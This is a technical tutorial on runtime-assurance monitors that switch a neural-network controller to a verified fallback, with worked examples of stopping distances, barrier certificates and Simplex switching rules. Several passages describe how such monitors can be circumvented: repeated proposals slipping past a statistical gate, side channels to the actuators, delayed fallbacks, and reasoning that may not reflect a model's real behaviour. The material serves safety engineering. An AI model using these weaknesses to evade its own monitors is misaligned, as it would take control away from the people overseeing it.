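# State-based safety monitors for learned controllers: how they work, how they are proved correct, and where they fail

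## What the monitor watches and what it ignores

A state-based safety monitor checks the condition of a physical system many times a second and hands control to a simple, trusted controller before the system breaks a safety limit. Engineers use one when the normal controller is too complicated to prove safe, as neural networks usually are. The monitor reads physical quantities such as distance, speed, temperature and pressure, and needs no readings from inside the network. Any guarantee it gives is about the physical system and should hold whether the network is good or bad.

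Suppose that a neural network is driving a car toward a wall, an example also used in the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). The car is the *plant*, the physical system under control. Its *state* is the set of variables that, together with future commands and disturbances, determine what it does next. On a straight road, the distance to the wall and the speed are enough. The network is the *learned controller*, which normally works the throttle and the brake but which nobody has proved safe. The *fallback controller* is a few lines of code that apply full braking. The *monitor* sits between the two controllers and the pedals, checks the state against a condition, and decides which controller's command reaches the pedals. *Runtime assurance* is the general name for mechanisms that enforce safety while a system runs. Terms vary between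 authors. Hobbs and colleagues call the two controllers "primary" and "backup", and they split the monitor into one part that checks the boundary and another that makes the decision.

The monitor repeats one cycle at a fixed rate, and the time between two of its decisions is the *control period*. Suppose the period is 0.1 seconds, the brakes slow the car by 8 m/s every second, and the engine can add at most 3 m/s every second. At the start of a period, the sensors measure a distance of 40 m and a speed of 20 m/s. The network, working from its camera images, commands the car to hold its speed, while the fallback controller commands full braking, as it always does. The monitor then checks whether the car has enough room to stop. Braking from 20 m/s takes 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. At worst, the network could apply full throttle until the next check, which would use up about 2 m of road and add nearly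 0.8 m to the braking distance, so the monitor requires 27.8 m at this speed. Because the car has 40 m, the monitor sends the network's command to the pedals unaltered, and the car travels 2 m before the next check.

Seven periods later, if the speed has not changed, the car is 26 m from the wall. The condition fails, the monitor sends the fallback's command instead of the network's, and the car stops a metre from the wall. The monitor has to act while the car is still some way off, because a car that has broken no limit may already be unable to avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Its state is in the *constraint set* (the states that break no limit at this moment) but outside the *safe set* (the states from which the plant can stay within its limits for ever).

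Nothing in this cycle depends on how the network arrived at its command, so the test stays the same even if the network's weights or training data change. The controller can even be human, as it is with Auto GCAS, a system that pulls fighter jets out of dives. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, describe the advantage as separation, meaning that the safety argument applies to the gate and a team can retrain or replace the learned component without repeating the argument. They prove a version of this in which the bound on the probability of a violation stays the same even if an adversary swaps the learned component mid-run. The proof requires, among other things, that somebody has certified the fallback beforehand and that the learned component has no other channel to the actuators. The second condition is easy to overlook.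 If the network in the car can reach the throttle by another route, the monitor cannot block commands sent that way.

### Monitors that look at the network

Many monitors for learned systems examine the network itself instead. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitor in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023). Monitors on the AI component largely detect inputs unlike the training data, while system-level monitors evaluate predefined conditions on data from defined interfaces. The monitor in the car is a system-level one, and it catches different failures from a monitor on the AI component.

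An activation monitor reads the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an image. In one design, sketched by Bensalem and colleagues, engineers record the network's high-level features for many past decisions, group similar ones together, draw a box around each group, and label the box good or bad according to whether the decisions in it were right. In operation, the monitor accepts a decision if its features fall in a good box and rejects it if they fall in a bad one. If the network has often mistaken pale walls for open sky, an activation monitor could recognise that pattern from 200 m away, when the car's distance and speed are still unremarkable.

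A test for unfamiliar inputs needs only the camera image and some record of the training data. It can raise an alarm the first time the car meets fog, before the network has made any mistake. A third kind of monitor reads the controller's stated reasoning, so it applies only to controllers that produce some, such as a language model that writes out a plan before it acts. If the plan includes a short cut through a closed yard, this monitor can detect it while the car is still parked, which no measurement of distance or speed would do. But it relies on the large assumption that the text reflects what actually produces the commands.

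The state monitor detects the car's approach to the wall whatever the cause. The car may be 26 m from a wall at 20 m/s even when the image is familiar, the activations are ordinary and the written plan is harmless. The cause may also lie outside the network, for example in a bug in the code that translates its output into pedal positions, and monitoring activations would not reveal it. However, the state monitor gives no early warning and does not diagnose the cause. If the network misreads the scene for ten minutes without consequence, the monitor does not react.

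Bensalem and colleagues note that the system can ignore a misclassified object when it does not affect the control decision. An alarm from inside the network is therefore evidence that the network may be wrong, but not necessarily that the car is in danger. The guarantees also differ. For a network with an activation monitor, Bensalem and colleagues aim for a statistical guarantee that, with confidence above 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε for inputs drawn from the distribution met in operation. They consider a deterministic guarantee infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. A state monitor can offer one, but only relative to a model of the plant, and their objection then applies to the model. For example, the brakes may not deliver the assumed 8 m/s per second on a wet road. They recommend running monitors at both levels and combining the results, which seems right,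 with the state monitor as the part that has to work when the others have missed something.

### With and without the proposed command

Monitors that do not inspect the network's internals, often called black-box monitors, come in two versions. The monitor described so far receives only the state. The other also receives the learned controller's proposed command and tests where that command would take the plant.

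The difference matters near the boundary. At 26 m and 20 m/s the state-only monitor must allow for full throttle in the next tenth of a second, so it intervenes. Suppose the network is already commanding braking at 5 m/s per second. One period later the car would be 24.0 m from the wall at 19.5 m/s, and full braking from there takes 23.8 m. A monitor that receives the command can calculate this and let the command pass, since the fallback could still stop the car. Wan and colleagues define an admissible action as one that breaks no limit and leaves the fallback feasible. A monitor that receives the command can also reject or modify single actions while the learned controller stays in charge. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "shielding" and uses "switching" for the transfer of control to the fallback.

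Reading the command makes a monitor vulnerable to repeated proposals. Wan and colleagues consider a gate that tests each proposal statistically and wrongly admits a bad one 5% of the time. The risk grows if the learned component may try again after a refusal, as planners that generate many candidates commonly do. If every candidate is bad and the test errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. The component need not be adversarial for this to happen. Their remedy is to certify the whole set of allowed actions at once, so that the error rate applies to the set and retrying does not increase the chance of admitting a bad action. A state-only monitor avoids the problem because its decision in a given period does not depend on what the network proposes.

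In either version, the monitor treats the network as a black box. The network already outputs commands, and the monitor can evaluate them with the same model of the car that it uses for braking distances.

### Safety and liveness

"Safety" has a narrower technical meaning here than in everyday use. The term comes from the theory of concurrent programs, where Leslie Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) separated two types of property that a correctness proof has to establish. A *safety property* states that something bad never happens, such as a car touching a wall, while a *liveness property* states that something good eventually happens, such as the car reaching its parking bay.

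Safety and liveness properties differ formally in whether a finite record of the system's behaviour can prove a violation. If a run breaks a safety property, it does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can repair it. A liveness property has no such moment, because however long the car has taken, it may still arrive. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defined liveness formally and showed that every property of a program's execution is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the car reaches the bay without touching the wall" combines the safety property that the car never touches the wall with the liveness property that it eventually reaches the bay.

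A state monitor handles safety and leaves progress to the learned controller. It uses the present state, and perhaps some history, to check whether the bad event is still avoidable. It has no corresponding test for whether the car will eventually arrive. The fallback doesn't help with progress either, since full braking protects the car from the wall by stopping it. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies the safety property. Bensalem and colleagues similarly note that a monitor so restrictive that every input triggers a warning makes a network safe but useless.

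A state-based monitor can enforce only those safety properties that engineers can write as limits on the state and that a simple fallback controller can uphold. Some safety properties don't qualify. For example, "the car arrives within ten minutes" is formally a safety property because it fails at a definite moment, when the ten minutes are up. A monitor with a clock could detect the failure, but it could prevent it only if it had a fallback controller that reliably drives to the bay on time, and such a controller would make the network largely unnecessary. Hobbs and colleagues consider only requirements written as inequalities on the state, such as "the two aircraft stay at least 30 metres apart".

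### From protection systems to Simplex

The idea is much older than learned controllers. A circuit breaker measures only the current and cuts the supply when the current is too large, no matter which appliance caused the overload. Large plants have more elaborate versions. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012), in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, report that Canadian regulations require the safety systems of a nuclear power station to be completely separate from its control systems and as isolated as possible from one another. Similar rules are common in other countries and in the process industries. Wassyng and colleagues add that manufacturers, not regulators, were by then pressing for these rules to be relaxed.

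The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed the *Simplex architecture* in the 1990s to make software upgrades safe. In this architecture, a monitor switches from an unverified controller to a verified fallback. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory that refused a proven improvement to its process because the last person to change the control code had shut down the line, which cost thousands of dollars. The standard defence against computer failure was to run identical copies of a program and take a majority vote, but this doesn't make upgrades safe. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Running copies of a neural network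 has a similar problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites correlated and design-level faults, which are common in learned components, as the reason for pairing different algorithms instead of duplicating one.

Sha and colleagues let the outputs of the old and new controllers differ, provided that both kept the plant within its requirements. They left the controllers' internal states out of the check so that programs of quite different designs could pass it. They included the plant's state because one judges a controller by the plant's observed behaviour. They also allowed an optional comparison between the new controller's output and that of a reference controller, so checks on commands were possible from early on. A new module first ran alongside the old one with its output monitored but unused, and took over once that output had settled. In demonstrations, a personal computer balanced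 an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software, bugs included. They reported that control could improve but never get worse. However, the pendulum is a toy plant with a well-understood model, and the report gives no failure statistics.

A learned controller fits the role of the untrusted upgrade fairly well, though it may never become trusted. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a Simplex design for mobile robots to guard a controller trained to imitate recorded behaviour, and reports that the system stayed safe under injected faults. Zheng and colleagues propose the same arrangement for controllers that contain large pretrained models. The learned part provides the capability, and the monitor sets how much authority it has at any moment.

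## Safe sets and the invariants that prove them

A monitor's guarantee is only as strong as the condition it checks. Checking only that the car is not touching the wall is too weak, because a car still clear of the wall may already be going too fast to stop. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) relates this weakness to the order in which things change. A command changes the acceleration, which changes the speed, which then changes the distance. No command can instantly change how fast the distance is shrinking, so a test on distance alone detects the danger only when it is too late for any command to help.

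### Forward invariance, control invariance and the viability kernel

Hobbs and colleagues write each safety limit as φ(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state and φ is a margin such as the distance to the wall. The constraint set contains the states where every margin is non-negative. A safe set contains only those states from which the margins also stay non-negative in the future.

A set of states is *forward invariant* under a given controller if the plant, once inside the set, stays inside while that controller is running. A safe set is a forward invariant part of the constraint set, so it depends on the controller. If the car's fallback controller brakes with half the force, the car needs twice the distance to stop, and many states that were safe under full braking are no longer in the safe set.

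A set is *control invariant* if at least one controller can make it forward invariant within the actuators' limits. The largest control invariant part of the constraint set is the *viability kernel*. It contains exactly the states from which some controller can keep the plant in the constraint set forever. The kernel depends on the plant, the actuators and the constraint set, but not on the choice of fallback.

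It is hard to find an invariant set that is also large. Small ones are easy to find. For example, the states in which the car is parked short of the wall form an invariant set under a controller that does nothing, but a monitor that accepted only those states would never let the network drive.

### The safe set for a car and a wall

The viability kernel for the car can be derived in a few lines of algebra. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the closing speed (positive toward the wall) and u the commanded acceleration, scaled to run from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). Then d changes at the rate −v, and v changes at the rate u.

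Under full braking, the speed falls by 1 in every unit of time, so the car stops after v units of time. Its average speed on the way is v/2, so it covers v²/2. The car can stop in time exactly when d ≥ v²/2, which for v above 0 gives the condition

h = 2d − v² ≥ 0.

If v is zero or negative, the car is standing still or backing away, and d ≥ 0 is enough. With the brakes assumed earlier, which slow the car by 8 m/s every second, the same argument gives h = 16d − v². At 20 m/s, h is 240 when the car is 40 m from the wall, 16 at 26 m and zero at 25 m.

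The rate of change of h follows from the rates of d and v:

dh/dt = 2(−v) − 2vu = −2v(1 + u).

While the car moves toward the wall, v is positive and 1 + u is never negative, so no permitted command can make h rise. Full braking holds h constant, and any gentler command makes it fall. If h is already negative, it therefore stays negative until the car stops. At that point v = 0 and h = 2d, so d is negative and the car has gone through the wall. No controller can prevent this, but full braking keeps the car safe from any state with h ≥ 0. The set of those states is therefore the viability kernel, the largest safe set.

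Few plants have a control invariant set that is this easy to find. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* calls the stopping-distance formula widely known for this system, but adds that computing a control invariant set is very difficult for nonlinear systems with many variables. Even with the car's dynamics, a plausible set may not be control invariant. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) tries four sets for a point mass that obeys the same equations. Three are control invariant. The fourth is not, and neither is the larger set that a reachability calculation produces from it, because the mass inevitably escapes at two points.

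### Nagumo's boundary condition

The stopping-distance argument works because the car's equations can be solved. Most plants have equations that can't be, so they need a test that uses only the rates of change. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo published one in German in 1942. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) provides an English version.

A state that changes continuously can leave a set only through its boundary, so it stays inside if it moves inward or along the boundary at every boundary point. For a safe set written as h ≥ 0, Hobbs and colleagues require the rate of change of h under the chosen controller to be at least zero wherever h = 0. The car under full braking meets this condition with no margin, because the rate of change, −2v(1 + u), is exactly zero at u = −1.

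Of the several theorems in Nagumo's paper, the simplest to apply requires the state to move strictly inward at the boundary, which the car does not do. A rate of exactly zero is not enough by itself to keep the state in the set. For example, a quantity x might be required not to exceed zero while changing at the rate 3x^(2/3). At x = 0 the rate is zero, so x may stay there forever. But x = t³ satisfies the same equation, also starts at zero with rate zero, and leaves the set by becoming positive when t > 0.

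A later theorem in the paper excludes such cases by requiring a form of Lipschitz condition. The rates of change at a state outside the set and at the nearest state inside it must differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the two states. The car meets this condition because, under full braking, its speed falls equally fast in every state and the distance shrinks at the rate v, so the rates at two states differ only by the difference in speed. A fallback whose command jumps abruptly as the state varies might not meet it, and would then need a separate argument.

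### Why the proof covers unlimited time

A condition such as h ≥ 0 is an *invariant* if it stays true once it is true. A safety proof that uses an invariant has three parts:

1. The starting state satisfies the invariant. For the car, somebody has to check that h ≥ 0 before the network first takes control.
2. Every step preserves the invariant. Nagumo's condition establishes this for the car under full braking.
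3. The invariant implies the safety limit. If h ≥ 0 and the car is moving toward the wall, then d ≥ v²/2, which is more than zero.

The plain limit d ≥ 0 passes the first and last of these tests but fails preservation, because a car still moving toward the wall at d = 0 will hit it.

The argument holds however long the car runs. Suppose the braking car reached a state with h below zero. There would then be a last moment at which h was zero, with h falling immediately afterwards, and the boundary condition rules that out whenever it occurs. For a plant that moves in discrete steps, the proof is by mathematical induction. The first state satisfies the invariant, and any state that satisfies it is followed by another that does, so every state satisfies it. A ten-minute simulation from one starting state, by contrast, gives information only about that starting state and those ten minutes.

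The preservation step in the car's proof covers only the fallback. While the network controls the car, h may fall, so the monitor also needs a rule for switching to the fallback before h reaches zero.

A condition can hold at every step without following from its truth at the previous step alone. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) handles such conditions with K-induction, which requires the condition to follow from its truth at the previous K steps together. The paper also cites a standard theorem that a discrete-time system is safe if and only if there is a function that proves it safe. If a search finds no such function, either the system is unsafe or the search was too narrow.

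### Four ways to find an invariant

The oldest way borrows from the theory of stability. A *Lyapunov function* behaves like stored energy: it is zero at a resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path that the plant can take. Since it only falls, the plant can never climb out of a region where the function is below some level, and that region is forward invariant. Hobbs and colleagues work through a case with the car's dynamics. The position x₁ and the speed x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1, and the controller acts like a spring with a damper, u = −x₁ − x₂. Their function is

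V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

If we ignore the limit on acceleration, V changes at the rate −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. The ellipse V ≤ 1 fits inside the permitted square and covers about 69% of it. Hobbs and colleagues note that the ellipse is not the largest invariant set available.

This method needs a controller that brings the plant to rest, which is more than safety requires, and someone must find the function V. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) describes earlier methods for computing such functions as relying on polynomial optimisation or on functions supplied by hand, which in practice limited them to polynomial systems with few variables.

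A *barrier certificate* is a function of the state that, in the sign convention where non-negative means safe, is non-negative at every starting state, negative at every unsafe state, and rising wherever it equals zero. Each property corresponds to one part of the invariant proof. The certificate does not require a resting point. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) gives the same three properties with the signs reversed.

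*Sum-of-squares optimisation* finds barrier certificates automatically when everything involved is a polynomial. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares, such as x² + 2xy + 2y² = (x + y)² + y², is never negative. The method expresses each property of the certificate as a requirement that some polynomial be a sum of squares, and searches for suitable coefficients with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. It generally cannot handle dynamics that are not polynomial. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues note in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) that someone usually has to choose the polynomial's terms carefully.

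The number of terms also stops the method from scaling. A general polynomial of degree four has 70 coefficients in four variables and 495 in eight. Kranzlmüller and colleagues ran a sum-of-squares tool called PRoTECT on a family of linear systems, and its running time grew roughly ninefold for every two variables added, from 0.8 seconds with four variables to 7.7 with six and 67.8 with eight. They also warn that numerical optimisation uses approximate arithmetic, so the certificates it produces are only candidates and still need to be verified.

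*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* tries to compute the viability kernel itself. For every state, it computes the smallest safety margin the plant would ever reach under the best possible controller. The kernel is the set of states where this margin is non-negative. The calculation solves a partial differential equation, usually on a grid of states, and can include an adversary. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) does this for the car's equations with a disturbance of up to 0.2 added to the speed, and keeps the plant in the safe set even under the worst such disturbance.

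In two dimensions the result is accurate enough to check other methods against. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this comparison and finds that a predictive controller with a barrier-function constraint had a smaller safe set than the true one. Higher dimensions are harder because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, and the six variables of a spacecraft's position and velocity need a trillion.

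The last of the four methods doesn't require writing down the safe set. The monitor simulates the fallback from the present state and accepts the state if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a small set already proved invariant. Hobbs and colleagues call this small set a *backup set*. For the car, it can be the set of states with v = 0, since a parked car stays parked. For a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, it can be a circle that the aircraft flies repeatedly, and for a spacecraft, a family of safe orbits. A few seconds of simulation are then enough to establish safety for all time, because the system stays in the backup set once it gets there. For the car, this procedure accepts exactly the states with h ≥ 0 if the simulation runs long enough for the car to stop.

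Hobbs and colleagues regard this as the practical choice for complicated plants, because one simulation is cheap even when there are many variables. It has weaknesses of its own:

- The simulation computes the path only at separate moments. A car at 20 m/s moves 2 m in a tenth of a second, so a path sampled at that rate could step over a post. Finer sampling or an added safety margin can close the gap.
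- Prediction errors grow with the length of the simulated path.
- Some backup sets have no thickness. If the set is "speed exactly zero", the slightest push takes the plant out of it, and the fallback must be able to bring the plant back.

The size of the backup set also matters because it determines how far ahead the monitor must simulate. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) shows this with the car's equations. The fallback heads for a backup set whose nearest point is 2 units short of the obstacle. The monitor simulates 2 seconds ahead, so it rejects any state from which the fallback would take longer than that to reach the backup set. Enlarging the backup set beforehand with a sum-of-squares calculation makes the safe set noticeably larger, and the primary controller keeps control for longer before the safety constraint takes effect.

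### Structure that makes large systems tractable

All four methods get harder, or at least harder to trust, as the number of variables grows, but some plants, including the car, have a structure that helps. If two cars receive the same command and one starts nearer to the wall and faster, it stays nearer and faster. Systems that preserve order in this way are called *monotone*. If larger values of every variable also mean more danger, checking the extreme corners of a box of states is enough to cover all the states inside it.

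Alavi and colleagues use this to train barrier certificates for very large systems from simulator queries alone. They certified a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators in 787 seconds with 13,666 queries, and a motorway traffic model with 1,000 variables in 542 seconds with about 151,000 queries. On a population model, two comparison methods succeeded with two variables but failed with three or more. One of the failed runs ran out of memory at 50 variables, and the rest did not converge within 12 hours.

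The comparison methods did not use the ordering, so these results mostly measure how much using it helps. Alavi and colleagues point out that one can embed any system in a larger monotone one, but their experiments with thousands of variables use systems that were already monotone. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of variables only if the number of boxes does not also grow, and training may end without a certificate.

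### Letting a network propose the certificate

A neural network can represent far more shapes than a polynomial of fixed degree, so researchers have begun to train networks as barrier functions. The training program samples states, tests the three properties at each, and adjusts the network when a property fails. This method requires the unsafe states to be specified in advance, and learning them from human labels is a separate problem.

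One network can guard another if somebody proves that the finished barrier network, which can be very small, has the three properties at every state. This is not circular, because the proof does not depend on how the training went. Without the proof there is no guarantee. Yu and colleagues say that training guides a network toward a correct certificate but does not ensure one, because a function may satisfy the properties at a million sampled states and fail between two of them.

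The usual remedy is to alternate between a learner, which proposes a function, and a verifier, which either proves the function correct or returns a state where it fails. The learner then adds that state to its training data. Vertovec and colleagues identify the verifier as the bottleneck, because the computation it needs grows with the size of the network and the number of state variables. Many verifiers use a general-purpose logic solver to check the exact nonlinear conditions. Vertovec and colleagues instead divide the state space into small regions and compute linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output and slope in each. If the bounds satisfy the conditions in a region, so does the network. Otherwise, the network may still satisfy them there, so the program divides the region further.

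Kranzlmüller and colleagues merge the learner and the verifier. Their program feeds whole sets of states through the network during training and penalises the worst output that each set could produce, so a training loss of zero is itself the proof. It succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 benchmarks with two to nine variables. FOSSIL, a tool that uses the loop, succeeded in seven of ten runs on a six-variable benchmark and eight of ten on an eight-variable one. The new method's success also depended on the choice of network. On a four-variable linear benchmark, it always succeeded with the simplest network, but with deeper ones it succeeded in 30% to 90% of runs.

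Any method can propose a certificate, because the verifier checks the result. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) fine-tunes a large language model to write certificates as formulas and reports a higher success rate than existing numerical and neural methods.

The verifier needs the plant's equations. Yu and colleagues treat the case where the equations are unknown and the system can only be run. Their monitor watches the states that occur, estimates the barrier function's rate of change from successive readings, and collects violations for retraining. This improves the certificate but, as they acknowledge, cannot show that it is correct at every state.

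### Verifying only where the plant can go

If a full proof takes too long, one can check the certificate during operation, and only in the region the plant could reach soon. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, tested this on a simulated satellite rendezvous, in which a chaser satellite approaches a target while staying inside a region along its line of sight. The state has six variables, three for relative position and three for relative velocity, and the controller sets the thrust along three axes every 0.1 seconds.

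The barrier functions in the study are networks of rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the state space into regions according to which units are active, and within each region it is a linear function, which is easy to check. *SEEV* (2024), the verifier that Henzinger and colleagues used for comparison, enumerates the regions along the boundary of the safe set and checks them all before deployment.

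The monitor checks far fewer regions. At each step, it computes every state the satellite could reach within a chosen lookahead, using the thrust limits but no other information about the controller. If none of those states is unsafe, the monitor does nothing more at that step. If one is unsafe, the monitor searches between the present state and the unsafe one for a linear region on the certificate's boundary, checks the barrier conditions there, and works outward through the neighbouring regions within reach. A failed check raises a warning, which can trigger a switch to a fallback.

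Henzinger and colleagues ran the monitor on 323 trajectories from random starting states, with barrier networks of four sizes.

| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | SEEV, before deployment | Trajectories with a warning, 40-step lookahead | Trajectories with a warning, 200-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | proved correct in 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × 8 | proved correct in 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 × 16 | no answer after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
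| 16 × 16 | found incorrect in 6 s | 5 | 181 |

SEEV took the least time on the largest network because a single counterexample refutes a certificate, whereas a proof has to cover the whole boundary. For the 8 × 16 network, the monitor found violations that SEEV had not reached in two hours. The exact number of violations is uncertain because the published counts for that network at 200 steps, 142 passes and 164 failures, do not add up to 323. The monitor's checks averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step, well within the 100-millisecond control period.

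However, the method's soundness theorem assumes that every check finishes before the next observation, so an average check time is not quite enough. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks may take longer near the boundary, where there are more regions to examine. A late answer would also do the most harm there.

A passed check proves that the certificate's conditions hold wherever the satellite can go within the lookahead, which is at most 20 seconds. It does not prove that they hold elsewhere. For example, SEEV had found the 16 × 16 network to be incorrect, but 142 of the 323 trajectories still passed at the longest lookahead because the satellite never came near a place where the certificate fails. A warning does not mean that a collision was coming, because the monitor allows for every possible thrust and the real controller uses only one.

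Safety after those 20 seconds depends on later checks. If a check fails, safety depends on a fallback whose own safe set has been proved in advance, and on a warning that arrives while the satellite is still inside that set. Henzinger and colleagues concede that a satellite already close to the edge may get its warning too late. Their experiments measured warnings and running times but did not include a recovery by a fallback. The experiments also used the same linearised model of the orbits to simulate the satellite's motion and to predict where it could go, so they did not test the predictions on a plant that behaved differently from its model.

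## The switching rule when only the state is seen

The switching rule must ensure that the state is still in the safe set when the fallback takes over. A monitor without access to the network's next command has only the state and the set U of commands the actuators can carry out, so it must allow for the worst command in U.

Let S be the fallback's safe set, T the control period, and x(t; u) the state that the plant reaches after time t if it starts from the present state and receives the commands u. The network may stay in charge for the coming period only if

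for all u with values in U: x(T; u) ∈ S, and x(t; u) breaks no limit at any time t from 0 to T.

If the condition fails for even one u, the fallback takes over. Here u is the whole sequence of commands during the period, because a network may run faster than the monitor and issue several commands between two checks. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) applies the same two-part test to a single proposed command, requiring that no unsafe state occur during the period and that the state at the end of it be recoverable. A monitor that sees no proposal has to apply the test to every permitted command.

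### The proof by induction

We claim that the state is in S at every check and that the plant breaks no limit between checks. We assume that the plant starts in S. Now suppose that the state is in S at some check.

If the test fails, the fallback controls the system for the next period. S is forward invariant under the fallback, so the state stays in S throughout, and no state in S violates a limit.

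If the test passes, the network controls the system until the next check. The proof does not depend on which commands the network issues, because they all belong to U and the test has already covered everything in U. The state is therefore in S again at the next check, and no limit is broken before then.

Either way the claim holds at the next check, and by induction it holds at all of them.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) prove a theorem of this kind in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots. They point out that the proof still needs one fact about the learned controller, the set of all commands it could output. Engineers can guarantee that every output lies in U by replacing any command outside U with the nearest one inside it. They could also shrink U to the commands that a particular network actually issues, which would let the network drive closer to the boundary. But then,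 as Desai and colleagues note, the controller would no longer be a black box, and the team would have to repeat the argument after retraining.

### How early the monitor must act

If the scaled car is moving at speed v = 1, with a period of 0.1 and accelerations between −1 and 1, full throttle is the worst command because it leaves the car both nearest to the wall and fastest. The "for all" condition therefore needs to be checked only for full throttle. In one period the car covers 1 × 0.1 + ½ × 0.1² = 0.105 and reaches a speed of 1.1. Stopping from that speed takes 1.1²/2 = 0.605. The monitor must therefore act at any distance below 0.105 + 0.605 = 0.71, although braking from speed 1 takes only 0.5.

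A monitor that switched to braking only when the car was 0.5 from the wall would leave the network in control at 0.51. One period of full throttle would then bring the car to 0.405 from the wall at speed 1.1, and even with full braking it would hit the wall at a speed of about 0.63.

For any speed and period, the same calculation gives the condition

d ≥ v²/2 + 2vT + T².

The first term is the stopping distance, and the other two are the extra margin needed because the monitor checks only once per period and does not see the command. With a period of 0.02, the car could get as close as 0.54.

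If the fallback takes effect one period after the monitor's decision, the monitor must switch earlier, because the network controls the car for two periods before braking starts. In that time the car can cover 0.22 and reach a speed of 1.2. It then needs 0.72 to stop, so the monitor must act at a distance of 0.94. This kind of delay occurs in SOTER, where the monitor and the fallback are separate programs on their own timers, and up to a full period can pass between the monitor's decision and the fallback's first command. Desai and colleagues therefore make the monitor check two periods ahead.

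The induction now needs a slightly stronger condition. While the network drives, the current state and every state the plant could reach within one period must lie in S. If the two-period test passes, this condition still holds at the next check. If it fails, the condition carried over from the previous check guarantees one safe period, during which the fallback starts.

The guarantee fails if the fallback starts later than that. Desai and colleagues simulated a surveillance drone for 104 hours and about 1,500 km, and counted 109 takeovers in which the fallback averted a potential failure, and 34 crashes. In every crash the monitor had switched, but the operating system had not run the fallback in time. If the 109 takeovers don't include the crashes, the fallback was late in nearly a quarter of the emergencies. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent such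 crashes, but they did not test this. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that the safety argument for any Simplex design is valid only if the monitor and the fallback both run in every control cycle. Where a network connection causes the delay, engineers can define the region to allow for a maximum delay. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes an earlier design, Net-Simplex, that does this.

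Many designs replace the worst-case calculation with a fixed margin. Hobbs and colleagues activate the fallback when h(x) ≤ ε, where ε is a small positive number. (Their tutorial prints the inequality as h(x) ≥ ε, which would activate the fallback deep inside the safe set and contradicts their explanation.) With periodic checks, ε must be at least the most that h can fall during one period. For the car, that is 4vT + 2T², or 0.42 at speed 1 and 1.22 at speed 3. If one fixed ε has to cover speeds up to 3, the fallback takes over from the network at a distance of 1.11 instead of 0.71 when the car is travelling at speed 1.

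*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a similar shortcut as common practice. Engineers shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on the fastest change of the state and the length of a time step, and the monitor switches whenever the state is outside the smaller region. This check takes little computation, but it uses the same margin everywhere, even where the state changes more slowly.

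The rule also works for quantities other than distance. Desai and colleagues use it to stop the drone from crashing with an empty battery. The fallback is a planner that lands it. The monitor subtracts the most charge that any command could use in two periods from the current charge, and switches if the remainder would not be enough to land. It assumes the drone is landing from the greatest height it reaches, whatever its current height. This is more cautious than necessary, but it lets engineers calculate the charge needed to land once, before the flight.

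### What the fallback must do

The safety proof requires the fallback to keep the plant in S from every state in S, using commands the actuators can deliver. The fallback must control the same actuators as the network and run often enough to take over within the time the test allows. Desai and colleagues add a liveness condition: from every state in S, the fallback must eventually bring the plant to a state from which the network can safely have control again. The safety theorem holds without this condition, but a single takeover could then end the mission.

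Full braking satisfies the safety condition but fails the liveness condition. If the network applies full throttle from 0.71, the car is on the boundary one period later, and the fallback brings it to rest at the wall. The switching rule requires a clearance of T² = 0.01 even for a stationary car, so the network never regains control. A fallback that stopped the car and then backed it away a little would satisfy both conditions.

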